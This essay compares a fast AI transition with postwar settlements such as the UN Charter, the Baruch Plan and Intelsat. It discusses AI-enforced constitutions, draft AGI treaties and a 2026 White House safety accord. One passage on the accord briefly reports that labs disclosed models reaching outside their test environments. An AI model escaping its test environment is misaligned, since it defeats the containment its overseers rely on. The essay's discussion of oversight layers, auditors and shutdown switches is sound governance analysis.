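In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the discoveries and upheavals of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, about 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The UN, the IMF, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union would all form in less than eight months.

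A fast AI transition would change more than the dates of events, because people would think and negotiate no faster than before. Moorhouse and the philosopher MacAskill compare a tenfold speedup to living through a century at its normal pace while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

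They expect something like this because AI research effort could grow much faster than human research effort, which grows by only about 4 per cent a year. In March 2025 they estimated that AI models of a given ability were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year, and that the computing power available to run them was growing 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends could multiply the number of AI "researchers" by 25 each year. Once AI did as much research as people do, total research effort would start to grow at close to that rate. This would cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing AI research. Fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less.

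Preparation for the UN Charter took three years. If technology changed ten times faster, those three years would bring as much change as thirty normally do, and the planners' rules might be out of date by the time they were finished.

Something similar happened on a small scale in 1945. Delegates signed the UN Charter on 26 June, and the first atomic test followed on 16 July, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar's timeline. The Charter has no rule on nuclear weapons. Truman had learned of the bomb only after he became president in April, and probably few of the delegates knew about it.

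### The Baruch Plan

Governments tried to supply the missing rule within a year. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission. Under it, an international authority would control all dangerous atomic activity and inspect every country, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto.

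The commission endorsed the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Van der Merwe and Hadshar describe that day's outcome as a defeat by Soviet veto.

More drafting time would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, because the American and Soviet governments disagreed about who should give something up first, as the United States and North Korea have since. But the delay would have done more damage if the technology had developed faster. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted about four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. At ten times the pace, it would have lasted about five months, less than the time the commission spent on the plan.

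### AI systems that enforce a text

A fast transition could also make hurried terms harder to change later. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of the forces that have loosened past institutions. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. MacAskill takes the central part of the argument from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman.

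A dominant country or coalition that wanted to preserve a constitution indefinitely could train an AGI to understand the text and aim to enforce it. It could then give this AGI control of the police and the army, or build police and military AI systems that obey the constitution. It could store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack would destroy it. As the working systems learned and changed, the country or coalition could periodically reload the original AGI to check that they still followed the text. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

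Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way. Each would have to verify that the other's police and military AI systems were loyal to the treaty, which would require much better methods of reading a system's goals from its internal workings.

Such a system would have changed much of the postwar record. It would have followed the natural reading of "concurring votes" and counted every abstention by a permanent member on a substantive question as a veto. It might also have refused to carry out Nixon's order to close the gold window. But its rulings would depend on what its makers told it to preserve. If they had told it to follow the drafters' intentions, it might have allowed Japan an army for self-defence, because Charles Kades had removed MacArthur's ban on one. Those instructions would have given it little help with the clause on Taiwan in the 1951 peace treaty,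 because the drafters had never agreed on who should own the island.

MacAskill also expects AI to weaken two other sources of change, one of which is death. Leaders might live indefinitely or copy themselves, and a ruler like Stalin could fill the army and the police with copies of himself. The Korean armistice came less than five months after Stalin died, and his successors' wish to end the war probably helped bring it about. The passing of generations has also helped settle disputes, such as the one over the Oder–Neisse line, so grievances as well as regimes might persist if people no longer died.

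Disruption could also become less common. Advanced AI could help rulers foresee disasters and prevent rebellions, and technological surprises would become rarer once people had made most of the possible discoveries. A single dominant power would have no rivals to overthrow it. Several powers could also hold their positions indefinitely if defence became much easier than attack.

A government would not need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure forty more. After *n* rounds it has covered 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years. If each round had a 90 per cent chance of success, the government would have about a 35 per cent chance of completing ten rounds, which would cover 10,230 years. The weak point is the assumption that each period of power can secure a period twice as long.

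The postwar record has only mild versions of this, such as the higher voting threshold that has preserved the American veto at the IMF. The United States needed other members to agree to raise that threshold, whereas a government with loyal AI police might not need anyone else's agreement.

### Two reasons for doubt

One objection to MacAskill's argument is that the effects of almost any decision fade over a long enough time. MacAskill answers that constant change in the past does not guarantee constant change in the future, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. He estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future turns out to be.

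The postwar record covers only eighty-one years, which is too short to settle a question about thousands of years. Over that period, some effects have outlasted the settlement terms that caused them. The 38th parallel is no longer the border in Korea, but the South is still far richer than the North.

The other objection is that the transition may not be fast. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists as one possibility that bottlenecks hold AI back, competitors soon catch up, and governments cope with the changes. New medicines need trials, power stations take years to build, and officials can refuse permission for either. If delays like these slow the technology itself, governments will have closer to the usual amount of time to negotiate, but if they slow only the governments, the governments will fall further behind the technology.

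### How fast a division of votes would go out of date

The four permanent members of the UN Security Council other than China produced about 47 per cent of world output in 1950 and produce about 22 per cent now, 76 years later. If change came ten times as fast, the same fall would take less than eight years, and a division of votes that was fair at the start would be badly outdated within a decade.

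Regular reviews would help only if they were much more frequent. The IMF must review its quotas at least every five years. If change came ten times faster, quotas could become as outdated between reviews as they now would in fifty years. To keep quotas as current as they are now, members would have to review them every six months, but the US Congress has taken years to approve the results of a single review.

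The example assumes that relative power would change ten times as fast as technology has changed it in the past, which is far from certain. Much of the pressure on the Security Council came from decolonisation and population growth, and AI would not obviously speed up either. Since 1945 the countries with too few votes have mostly grown stronger, which has given them more to bargain with, but AI might shift the balance in the opposite direction. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to turn even a small lead into a decisive one. The leading country would then have fewer votes than its power suggested, and the others would struggle to defend theirs.

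AI enforcement would make either kind of mismatch harder to cope with. Governments have dealt with the Charter's age largely by reinterpreting it, and a system that enforced the original text would prevent that.

### Preparing before the crisis

MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start some of the work now. They accept that advanced AI could help with many later problems, but think agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. They also propose early work on the rights of digital beings and property claims in space, as well as AI tools to help people reason and strike deals.

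The main historical support for this is that most of the work on the UN Charter was done before the San Francisco conference. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, who based their note on only about twenty hours of research, also describe contributions from people outside government. A commission founded by the historian James Shotwell wrote a report that became the basis of the State Department's proposal for Dumbarton Oaks. In Britain, the historian Charles Webster wrote influential case studies of earlier agreements.

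Campaigning groups at the conference itself had less effect. They got the word "education" into the Charter, along with a commission on human rights and a formal role for non-governmental organisations, but the great powers ignored them on the veto. The Charter seems to have been much easier to influence before governments had agreed on a draft.

Preparation also included persuading the public. The State Department sent the text of the Dumbarton Oaks proposals to more than 1.25 million people. The share of Americans who had heard of them rose from 43 per cent in December 1944 to 60 per cent in March 1945. Wilson's experts had also prepared for the 1919 peace talks, but the Senate rejected the treaty.

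### Intelsat and temporary commitments

The other proposed remedy is to make early agreements explicitly temporary. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the best precedent, Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites.

In August 1962 Congress passed an act creating a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global communications satellite system with other countries. The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and feared that the telephone company AT&T would build a monopoly serving only rich countries. It negotiated with a small group of allies and left out the UN, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delay. The resulting agreement entered into force on 20 August 1964, two years after the act. Britain later published it as the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for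 a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

Votes depended on the use of international telephone lines, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 per cent, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans on their own could only delay them.

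In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later. It opened a conference in February 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979. The temporary terms had lasted eight and a half years, and the permanent ones were worse for the United States, the strongest member.

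Few postwar provisional arrangements ended as neatly as Intelsat's. The Potsdam terms on Poland's border and the GATT protocol had no deadline for a permanent replacement. The fate of the UN Charter's review conference suggests that a date alone would not have been enough. Intelsat's interim terms required one government to call the negotiations, and the European members had good reason to insist on those negotiations. Everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could get better terms by waiting. The United States also needed other countries to build or allow ground stations.

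Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes MacAskill's draft treaty, which is modelled on Intelsat. Nine founding countries would develop AGI together. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The treaty would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

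Five years may be too long, because at tenfold speed they would bring fifty years of change. If the American lead grew in that time, the other founders would have little left to bargain with. The Intelsat report makes the related point that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if it expects to become more dominant. MacAskill's draft therefore includes physical safeguards. Every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, and no single country could unlock the finished model. These safeguards would probably do more than the deadline to give the other founders real bargaining power in the later negotiations.

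### The White House accord and other quick arrangements of 2026

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let US officials evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A month later President Trump signed an order encouraging developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of early access. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government did not publish the framework behind the order, and the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to release it. By contrast, even the smaller states of 1945 had roughly six months to study the Dumbarton Oaks proposals.

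The most prominent arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of control over their most advanced models: internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models had reached outside their test environments.

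Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump compared the one-page text to "a constitution", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The government's AI task force formally adopted its own charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

The task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the auditors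 have no deadline for finishing.

| What helped postwar terms last | Postwar example | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that are hard to change | UN veto | None |
| A government able and willing to defend them | Soviet troops in East Germany | Able, but the accord sets no penalties |
| People who would lose from repeal | Japan's new landowners | Few so far, perhaps auditors later |
| Room to adapt | IMF | A great deal |
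| A permanent staff | IMF | A task force now, company teams and auditors by the end of 2026 |
| No agreed alternative | Korean armistice | Possibly, if Congress passes no law |

Of these features, room to adapt is the one the accord has most of, but for now it is mainly a weakness. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) points out that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

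GATT, which was also easy to accept, is the most encouraging precedent. But a country that broke its GATT promises could lose the benefits of other countries' tariff cuts, whereas a company that neglects the accord saves money and the other signatories have no stated way to respond. The accord may still matter if the auditors and board committees become established and a later law gives them powers, a possibility the text mentions. Without a law, the accord will probably last only as long as the companies find it convenient.

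### Where the comparison fails

The postwar record contains only about a dozen major cases, and many of them are famous because they survived. The cases are also not independent, since the same few governments made most of them during the same war and its aftermath. They cannot provide a reliable estimate of how long an AI agreement would last, and none of them involved a system that could enforce its own written terms.

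The postwar settlements were also made by states, which rarely disappear. Companies can merge, fail or change owners within a few years, so their commitments may be less durable. But a government that wants to enforce those commitments can make that easier by turning them into law, whereas no higher authority could make the permanent members of the UN Security Council keep their promises.

Even Intelsat was mainly a project of governments. The US government developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled all the launchers, as Forethought notes, whereas private companies lead AI development and own almost all the specialised chips. The United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, because it needs chips made in Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands. This dependence gives those allies more influence over the terms, but could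 slow negotiations. AI also has much greater military value, so governments may be less willing to share it.
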